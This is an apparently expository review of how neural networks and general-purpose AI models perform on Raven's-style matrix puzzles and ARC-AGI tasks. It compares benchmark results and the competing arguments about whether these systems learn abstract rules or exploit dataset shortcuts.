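Zhang and colleagues tested ALANS on relation types absent from training, the hardest kind of novelty. The model trained only on constant and progression rules and was tested on arithmetic rules. With answer choices generated as in I-RAVEN, it scored 65.6%, compared with 29.1% for the best neural network. With the training and test rules swapped, the scores were 65.9% and 31.9%. When ALANS received the correct attribute values instead of perceiving them, it scored 86.6% on the first test and 91.0% on the second.

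The comparison puts the neural networks at a disadvantage because they had only 6,000 training problems. ALANS also had more supervision than Eren and colleagues suggest. Its training objective includes the correct operation for each attribute, although they write that it doesn't need rule annotations.

The designers also gave ALANS a scale that orders the attribute values. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this scale with unrelated codes for the values, accuracy on the unseen arithmetic rules fell from 65.6% to 32.1%. ALANS can work out an arithmetic operation that never occurred in training, but this ability depends heavily on the built-in assumption that attribute values behave like numbers.

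## General-purpose AI models on matrix puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Researchers built or trained all the networks described so far to solve puzzles of this kind. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini are already trained on huge collections of text and images, so a tester only has to show them a puzzle with instructions. Their scores are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely know which puzzles the models saw in training.

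### Pictures and strings in NeuroCognition

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* presents NeuroCognition, a benchmark from March 2026 that adapts three psychological tests, including Raven's. The image version of the Raven's test uses 140 problems from the RAVEN dataset, 20 for each of the seven layouts. The model receives the grid and the eight choices as a single picture.

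The text version has 200 newly generated 3×3 grids of character strings, with one rule for the rows and another for the columns. For example, the strings might grow from three characters to five to seven along each row, while the column rule requires an even number of vowels. The model either picks the missing string from eight options or writes its own, in which case a program accepts any string that follows the rules.

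The image scores below are averages over the seven layouts. For text, the researchers give exact figures for only three models.

| Solver | Images | Text, multiple choice | Text, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0% | – | – |
| GLM 4.6V | 35.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
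| o4-mini | 20.7% | – | – |
| GLM 4.5V | 12.9% | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0% | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| People | 81.4% | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast answered without step-by-step reasoning because they had used up their output limits when allowed to reason. The human figure for images (84.4% in other papers) comes from the original RAVEN study, and the text figures come from a pilot with nine people.

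People did much better on the pictures than on the strings, while the three models did better on the strings. Grok 4 Fast wrote a correct string more than half the time but did no better than guessing on the pictures. The researchers conclude that the gap between models and people comes mainly from the format, and that the difficulty with images comes from the models rather than the task.

Two results support this. GPT-5 solved eight of the 20 problems with one figure above the other, but only one of the 20 with two figures side by side. The two layouts use the same kinds of rule, so a model that couldn't infer the rules should have done about equally badly on both. However, with ten models and seven layouts, a few gaps of this size could arise by chance. The second result involves RAVEN's faulty answer choices. A model that read the eight choices accurately could have scored about 90% by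 majority vote. None came close, so the models either misread the choices or did not try a majority vote.

But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate seeing from reasoning, because the strings are different puzzles with different rules, not descriptions of the RAVEN pictures. A model that can count vowels may still fail to find the rule that three shapes recur in every row, even if someone lists the shapes for it. *Lost in Perception* (2026) separates the two better by re-testing models on physics and geometry problems they failed as images, in a form meant to remove the difficulty of reading the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed, so perception had caused many of its errors. LLaMA-4 Maverick solved only 7%, which suggests that reading the picture was not its main difficulty.

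The NeuroCognition researchers also tried adding hints to the prompt, listing the kinds of rule to look for, including fixed steps, adding or removing figures, and distribution of three. The hints made no significant difference across the ten models, on images or text. The researchers infer that the models struggle with the abstract reasoning itself, not with knowing which patterns to consider. Poor perception would explain the image result equally well, because a list of rules doesn't help a model that misreads the panels.

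In their written reasoning, some models described features that were not in the picture, and others passed over simple rules in favour of elaborate ones. In one text problem, the rule concerned the types of character, but Gemini 3 Pro noticed string lengths of 6, 10 and 13 in one row and 6, 9 and 12 in the next, and took them for a rough arithmetic progression.

### The same flaw in the text choices

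Another problem with the multiple-choice text scores is that the right answer will often be the one that most resembles the others, as in RAVEN. This is because the researchers made the seven wrong strings by altering the right one, for example by swapping two neighbouring characters or adding one.

This could explain two results. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.5 points higher with choices than without, and Grok 4 Fast 13.5 points higher, although people gained nothing from choices. Turning reasoning off also raised multiple-choice text scores in the four models that the researchers compared, but had no consistent effect on free answers. The researchers suggest that long reasoning lets the wrong choices confuse the models. Alternatively, a model may be able to spot the most typical string without reasoning about the grid. Free answers avoid this problem, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast still outscored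 the nine people on them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) places those two models at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. The scores in the table for GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini models are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

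### Video models that draw the answer

A solver that has to draw the missing panel can't use the answer choices. Deng (2025), in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, tested six video generators this way. Each received a picture of an unfinished matrix and a written instruction, and produced an eight-second video that was supposed to end with the completed grid. Human raters and GPT-4o compared each video's last frame with the correct solution, and their scores agreed closely.

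OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 73% of the matrices, and the six models averaged 42.2%. Sora 2 did well on progressions in shape and number but had trouble with rotations and with problems that combined several rules. Google's Veo 3.0 did well on colour sequences and simple rotations, while Luma Ray 2 solved none of the matrices.

Each model attempted only 15 matrices. Sora 2 solved 11 of them (73%), so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The findings for particular rules are based on even fewer puzzles. Still, random drawing would almost never produce the right panel, so 11 correct answers are good evidence that Sora 2 used the pattern in the grid.

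Another of Deng's tasks, "Sudoku", resembles a matrix rule. Each puzzle was a 3×3 grid with one number missing. If every row and column must contain the same three numbers, this is the distribution-of-three rule with digits. Veo 3.0 solved all 15 puzzles and Sora 2 solved 14.

### Further training on one collection

A tester can regain some control by training a finished model further on known puzzles, which is called fine-tuning. Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, did this with Qwen3VL-8B, a much smaller relative of the model that led on NeuroCognition's images. They used four collections of mixed visual puzzles, with the questions in Turkish. One of these, BİLSEM, consists of practice questions for Turkey's centres for gifted pupils. The model learned from worked solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had written. These are some of the results:

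| Further training on | PuzzleVQA | BİLSEM | Visual Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| PuzzleVQA and MM-IQ | 72.0% | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| PuzzleVQA | 52.0% | 24.0% | 34.0% |
| Visual Puzzles | 34.0% | 42.0% | 20.0% |

The second row looks like a clear case of a model learning one dataset. Accuracy rose by 38 points on new problems from PuzzleVQA, which the model had trained on, but by only 3 and 6 points on the two collections it had not trained on. With about 100 test problems per collection, these smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

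However, training on PuzzleVQA alone raised accuracy on Visual Puzzles by 18 points, more than training on Visual Puzzles itself did. There may be some transfer between collections, but it is erratic, and adding MM-IQ to the training data removed most of the gain. Sule and colleagues write that their best result shows that models "can genuinely learn logical deduction". That claim is too strong, because most of the visible gain is on a familiar collection and they did not hold out any rules from training.

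Larger models did better without further training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% on PuzzleVQA, 64% on BİLSEM and 46% on Visual Puzzles, while GPT-5.2 scored 66%, 60% and 28% respectively. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 22.1% on the RAVEN pictures, so a model's score on one set of visual puzzles is a poor predictor of its score on another.

### When the training data are unknown

WReN's score of 12.5% on the held-out shape-colour split was informative because Barrett and colleagues knew that no training problem had a rule on that attribute. Nobody can make such a split for GPT-5 without knowing what OpenAI trained it on. Its training data may include RAVEN and PGM, which have been public for years, along with papers that explain their rules.

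A model could have benefited from this material by memorising particular problems and their answers, practising on other problems from the same generator, or reading a description of the rules. Deng and the NeuroCognition researchers generated new problems, which rules out only the memorisation of answers. Success on new problems therefore shows at least that a model can handle new drawings of familiar kinds of rule, the lowest level on the scale of novelty in the first section. The model may be able to do more, but the score alone can't establish that.

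Low scores are no easier to interpret. A model that scores 10% on RAVEN may have been trained on all the rules but be unable to recognise what the images show, so its score does not necessarily mean that it failed because the rules were new.

A better test of unseen rules would use rules invented for it and keep the problems secret. The ARC-AGI tests come closer to this than RAVEN does.

### ARC-AGI: a new rule for every task

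François Chollet devised ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles puzzles unlike those it has practised on. In the first two versions, a task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One task might require filling in enclosed areas, and another moving a shape until it hits a wall. Each task has its own rule, whereas PGM builds more than a million problems from 29 triples.

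Among the six NeuroCognition models with published ARC-AGI-2 scores, those that did better on the RAVEN pictures also tended to do better on ARC-AGI-2 (a correlation of 0.87). However, six models is a very small sample, and Gemini 3 Pro strongly influences the correlation because it scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 while the others scored below 10%.

Even when each task has a different rule, unknown training data remains a problem. According to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of an analysis by the test's organisers, some models correctly used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours without being told it. They had probably been trained on ARC data, so the format and the typical kinds of rule were no longer new to them, though this doesn't mean they knew the rules of the test tasks.

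The organisers of ARC-AGI-2 keep some of its tasks hidden. The best competition entry scored 24.03% on these tasks in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen built the 2026 entry for this competition, so the result shows that AI can work out new rules in a known format, but not that general-purpose models can do so unaided.

### ARC-AGI-3 and how it differs from a matrix

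The third version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and consists of small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the solver receives a 64×64 grid of numbers standing for 16 colours, and a list of permitted actions. It isn't given a list of objects, the rules or the goal.

| | Matrix puzzle | ARC-AGI-3 |
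|---|---|---|
| Goal | Known: find the panel that fits | The solver has to discover it |
| Evidence for the rule | All visible at the start | Appears as the solver acts |
| Answer | One panel, usually from eight choices | A long series of actions |
| Score | Right or wrong | Number of actions compared with people new to the game |

A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so a solver that finishes every level by trial and error can still score poorly.

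The best score for a general-purpose model on the semi-private set of games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, for about $26,000. This test used the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game), which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. ARC Prize also found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

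The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With a second harness, it was above 98% at both settings. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness. That is right about the difference between the two scores, but the second harness lets the model remember what it has already worked out, rather than telling it how the games work. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes would probably do worse too. Other harnesses give the model more help. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes it write each game's rules as a program and test them against what has happened so far.

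Newer models have exceeded Astra's September scores. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% with the standard harness, and that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard-harness score, at 81.2%.

These results are better evidence of how well a solver handles unseen rules than any score on RAVEN, since the solver has to discover how each game works and can't pick from a list of answers. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. NVSA could only choose among rules its designers had written.

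It is still unclear how new the rules were to Astra. ARC Prize has published some of the games, so newer models may have trained on similar ones, and the hidden games draw on the same basic knowledge of the world. A new game may therefore combine familiar mechanics in a new way rather than introduce a kind of relation that is new to the model. The games also avoid much of the difficulty models had with RAVEN, because the solver receives the colours as exact numbers and doesn't have to judge the shape, size and shade of figures in a picture.

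## Abstraction or regularities of one dataset: the arguments compared

Researchers who accept the same scores still disagree about what the networks learned. Barrett and colleagues think networks can learn abstract principles, within limits. Webb, Frankland and colleagues think comparing pairs is not enough, and that rules transfer only if the design keeps the objects' features out of the reasoning. Mitchell doubts that scores on matrix puzzles can show which view is right.

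### Barrett and colleagues: abstract principles, within limits

Barrett and colleagues count it as evidence of abstraction when a model applies a known relation to a new attribute, such as progression to colour. They don't treat this as the only such evidence, and write that there is no single, objective way in which a model should generalise beyond its experience.

On this broad view, WReN learned something abstract, since it could partly recombine familiar triples (41.9% on new pairs).

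The obvious objection is that a principle should still work when the attribute changes, yet WReN scored 12.5% when shape colour was new. Barrett and colleagues' best reply is that people's principles have limits too. Suppose one panel has small and medium shapes and the next has medium and large ones. XOR then requires small and large shapes in the third, but someone who had only used XOR on colours might well look for shapes that grow or shrink. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) also finds that people misgeneralise abstract rules, and argues that their errors reveal assumptions that accuracy scores alone would not show. Failing to extend a rule therefore doesn't prove that a solver never learned it.

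But this argument has limits. A person who hesitates can check a guess against the two complete rows, which WReN also received. Hesitating over an odd case such as XOR on size is also very different from scoring at chance on every kind of rule about shape colour.

### Webb and colleagues: the relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues blame the Relation Network's pair function, g, because it can pass on details of a single object. If most training rows with the pattern ABA happened to begin with a round character, for example, training would reward g for passing on roundness. Taking an inner product of the two embeddings largely prevents this.

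More broadly, they want to explain how people learn from so few examples. They write that young children can typically learn relational tasks from fewer than about 20 examples, whereas standard networks need thousands. They also describe a counting study in which the learner must hand over a requested number of objects. Children master the first few numbers slowly, then at around five they quickly learn to count higher. The ESBN showed the same jump, while an LSTM took longer over each new number. The ESBN had learned to stop when the count matched the request, whatever the number. This is a good example of an abstract procedure, although it depends on detecting a match, which is what the ESBN's design does best.

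Mondal and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They replaced the bottleneck in Slot-Abstractor with ordinary cross-attention, which passes on the objects' features. When the models were trained on five characters and tested on the other 95, the replacement lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 43.9% on distribution-of-three and from 91.6% to 58.2% on match-to-sample. However, the replacement also stopped this part of the network from comparing the objects' features with each other, so the drop could come from passing on the features, from losing the comparison, or from both.

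The best reply to Webb and colleagues is the work of Hill and colleagues, who changed the training data but not the network's design. When trained on problems with contrasting wrong answers, WReN reached 95% on familiar attributes in new pairings, with its pair function still unrestricted. The standard deviation of scores across the ten trained networks also fell from 21 points to under 2. An unrestricted function can evidently learn a transferable rule if the training problems leave it no easier way to succeed.

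The two findings are compatible. Hill and colleagues used 600,000 training questions, while the tests in which the bottleneck did better use few objects and sometimes only a few hundred problems. A bottleneck may matter most when the data are too limited to rule out wrong solutions. Bottlenecks also have not solved the harder kinds of transfer, since Slot-Abstractor scored only 20.4% on PGM's held-out triples.

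Webb and colleagues concede that human reasoning is not purely relational, so they suggest studying a graded bottleneck that lets some features through. They also accept that human abstraction depends on education and culture as well as on the architecture of the brain.

### Mitchell: the wrong kind of evidence

Mitchell defines abstraction more demandingly, as extending a concept to situations far from the original ones. Someone who understands bridges can also make sense of a bridge of ants, the bridge of a song or bridging the gender gap. Raven's test is useful for assessing people because it samples a general ability they acquired elsewhere.

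She makes three criticisms of the work on matrices. Accuracy can mislead, as it did on RAVEN, where a network reached about 90% without seeing the grid. Training on a huge set of matrices defeats the purpose of the test, because extensive practice would invalidate the test for people too. The trained networks also cannot transfer their skill to any other task.

Mitchell cites no experiment for the last criticism, and it is partly true by construction, because a network with inputs for 16 panels and outputs for eight choices can't attempt a different task unless someone modifies it. A fairer test would modify two networks in the same way, one already trained on matrices and one untrained, and compare how quickly they learned a new task. A suitable task would be letter-string analogies, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?"

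The strongest defence of training is that people also bring years of experience to the test. Barrett and colleagues make this point, and Mitchell herself accepts that developing core concepts in early childhood can count as training. A network with random initial weights has to learn from the puzzles what a shape is. But the need to learn shapes justifies only some of the training. Slot-Abstractor had already learned, by redrawing panels, to separate objects, and it still scored only 71.3% on the neutral split after training on 240,000 problems. It must have used most of those problems to learn the rules.

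Avoiding training does not guarantee abstraction either. Mitchell describes a program by Lovett and colleagues that solved 56 of the 60 problems in Raven's standard test without training on matrices. But people had already done much of the abstraction by dividing the pictures into objects and programming in the relations it looked for.

Mitchell makes seven proposals for better research and evaluation. PGM and RAVEN satisfy only some of them:

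| Proposal | Reason | Do PGM and RAVEN satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use idealised tasks, such as shapes or letter strings | Researchers can state what knowledge the task assumes | Yes |
| Require only core knowledge of objects, numbers, space and agents with goals | This makes comparisons with people fairer | Mostly |
| Test each system on several kinds of task | A system can overfit to one kind | No |
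| Allow little or no training on the task itself | Abstraction means adapting existing knowledge to new situations | No |
| Include tasks in which the solver produces its own answer | Choosing from a list probably leaves more room for shortcuts | No |
| Use hidden problems that people write and regularly replace | Systems can overfit to a fixed set, and generators can leave clues | No |
| Measure robustness as well as accuracy | A solver with the right concept should cope with noise, variations and more complex examples | Partly, through PGM's splits |

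The proposal that people should write the problems conflicts with Barrett and colleagues' method. They could withhold every rule on shape colour only because a program had generated the puzzles from known triples. Handwritten problems make it harder for a system to exploit the generator, but nobody could write a million of them with exactly one rule missing. Researchers can therefore use generated splits to test what a network can do with a known gap in its training, and handwritten problems to test how far an existing ability extends.

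Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, put the proposal about robustness into practice. They wrote ARC-style tasks for 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten varied tasks per concept and three test grids per task. A solver that succeeds on one task by luck or by a trick should fail on others about the same concept. They report that Odouard and Mitchell had earlier run this kind of evaluation on programs that had beaten people on RAVEN, and found that the programs had not learned general concepts. Although the ConceptARC tasks were handwritten, a few are ambiguous, and in a few the solver can succeed just by copying the input.

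In 2023, GPT-4 solved at most 33% of the test grids for any concept, even with three attempts at each. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% overall at its first attempt when given the grids as numbers, while people solved 73% from pictures. Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* whether o3 had used the intended concepts. They had the models state their rules as well as produce the grids, then classified the rules by hand.

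In one task, the examples showed the top and bottom objects disappearing. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number representing their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids.

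With pictures, accuracy instead understated how often o3 found the intended rule. When it could use Python, o3 stated that rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Mitchell's point that accuracy misleads therefore applies to low scores too, since they can lead critics to underrate a model that has found a rule but cannot carry it out. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

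### Unfamiliar values

A network may fail on new problems because it can't perceive values outside its training range. This would explain why WReN's accuracy was only 17.2% on extrapolation but much better on interpolation. It would not explain the 19.0% on held-out triples, because training included every size, shape and shade of grey in those problems.

Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, removed the need for perception by giving a transformer I-RAVEN problems as text, with a number for each figure's type, size, colour and angle. Li trained the transformer without any progressions and then tested it on them, making this one of the few experiments to withhold a whole relation type. The transformer scored 47.0% on the omitted rule, compared with 92.6% on familiar ones, and poor perception cannot explain this failure.

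The transformer's 47.0% may overstate its ability to handle progressions. It scored between 44% and 50% on each of the seven layouts, whereas its scores on familiar rules ranged from 80% to 100%. The transformer would score about 50% if it used familiar rules on other attributes to narrow the eight choices to two and then guessed. However, Li describes the test problems as containing only the omitted rule, so this interpretation is uncertain.

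When Li also omitted arithmetic rules, accuracy on the omitted rules fell to 31.5%. The remaining rules, constant and distribution-of-three, do not depend on the order of the values. A network could solve those problems by treating the values as arbitrary names, without learning that grey 4 comes between grey 3 and grey 5. It would then have little basis for recognising a progression, even if it were given the exact values.

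Webb and colleagues applied temporal context normalisation after the encoder, so it could not restore differences that the encoder had already lost. Accuracy on the nearest range of new values still reached 77.0%, so the encoder must have preserved many of the differences. This suggests that networks without normalisation fail partly because their later layers rely on absolute values. But Webb and colleagues trained the encoder together with the normalisation, and the encoder might have preserved less without it.

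One could isolate the role of perception by repeating PGM's extrapolation split with exact values in place of pictures. The network would train on progressions such as 1, 2, 3 and be tested on progressions such as 7, 8, 9. If it failed only with pictures, the problem would be perceptual. If it also failed with numbers, it would have learned progressions in a form that did not extend to new values.

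### Relations tied to particular attributes

A network might learn "progression in size" and "progression in number" as two unrelated skills, with no general idea of progression to apply to colour. This explanation predicts the failures on held-out triples and on shape colour, but it does not explain the failure on extrapolation, where the test uses familiar relations on familiar attributes.

It also does not explain why a relation becomes tied to an attribute in the first place. Hill and colleagues trained a recurrent network with contrasting wrong answers, and it scored about 80% on held-out attributes, so the tie is not inevitable. They also examined the network's internal state just before it received an answer choice. After contrasting training, the states grouped more by relation than by attribute. After training with random wrong answers, the groups for different relations overlapped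 more. This fits the idea that ordinary training does too little to make a network represent the relation separately.

PGM's rules would allow a direct test, because progressions can govern five attributes: the size, colour, number and type of shapes, and the colour of lines. Researchers could train four networks with progressions on one, two, three or four of these attributes, and test all four networks on the fifth. Three precautions would be necessary:

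- Every network should get the same total number of progression problems.
- Training should include other rules on the fifth attribute, so that the network has a reason to represent it.
- Each test problem should have only one triple, so that familiar rules can't help.

If accuracy rose with the number of attributes, the network would be learning a more general concept of progression. If accuracy stayed near chance, the network would probably be learning each progression as a separate skill.

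### Three-part rules built from pairs

Webb and colleagues attributed the Relation Network's score of 35.6% on distribution-of-three to the difficulty of building three-part rules from pairs. This explanation also predicts WReN's trouble with XOR.

Results on consistent union, PGM's version of distribution-of-three, count against this explanation. In Jahrens and Martinetz's experiments, a network with a single relational layer, trained with L2 regularisation and the Adam optimiser, scored 91.1% on consistent union and 87.9% on progressions, which require comparing only neighbouring panels. XOR was much harder, but changing the optimiser raised a single-layer network's score on it to 81.5%. With over a million training problems, a network that compares panels in pairs can therefore learn at least some three-part rules well.

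The explanation also concerns how hard a rule is to learn, and gives little indication of whether it will transfer. Jahrens and Martinetz's three-layer network had largely overcome the difficulty with XOR, yet it scored only 14.9% on extrapolation.

A fair experiment would compare XOR with a two-part rule that is otherwise as similar as possible. In rows of three bits, "the third bit equals the first" is a good match because four of the eight possible rows obey each rule. Researchers could measure how many examples a pairwise network needs to learn each rule, then repeat the measurement with a network that applies a function to all three bits at once. The second network is needed because XOR may be harder for any network. The pairwise design would be responsible only if the gap between the two rules were much larger for the pairwise network.

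### Shortcuts

The remaining explanation is that the network learned to score well without using the intended rule. This would explain why a context-blind network, which sees only the answer choices, reached 90% on RAVEN, and why some networks scored lower on I-RAVEN.

The choice of wrong answers used in training can account for failures that look like difficulties with new values. Hill and colleagues withheld every second value from training and tested their recurrent network on questions with contrasting wrong answers. It scored 45% after training with random wrong answers and 93% after training with contrasting ones. The values were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so unfamiliarity was not the main cause of the lower score.

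Shortcuts in the answer choices do not explain WReN's failures on PGM nearly as well, because WReN scores each choice separately. It could still have used a shortcut that involves the grid. Beger and colleagues' results show that a solver can use such shortcuts even when it has to produce the answer itself, so Mitchell's proposal to use tasks that require this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

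Hill and colleagues changed only the wrong answers, which is a good way to isolate a shortcut in the choices. But their results suggest that training on contrasting answers is not a complete solution. On questions with random wrong answers, the network trained only on contrasting ones did somewhat worse than the network trained on random ones. A solver that had learned to work out the relation and apply it should not have done worse, so both networks had adapted to some extent to the kind of wrong answer they trained on. A stricter test would make the wrong answers in a third way that neither network had encountered.
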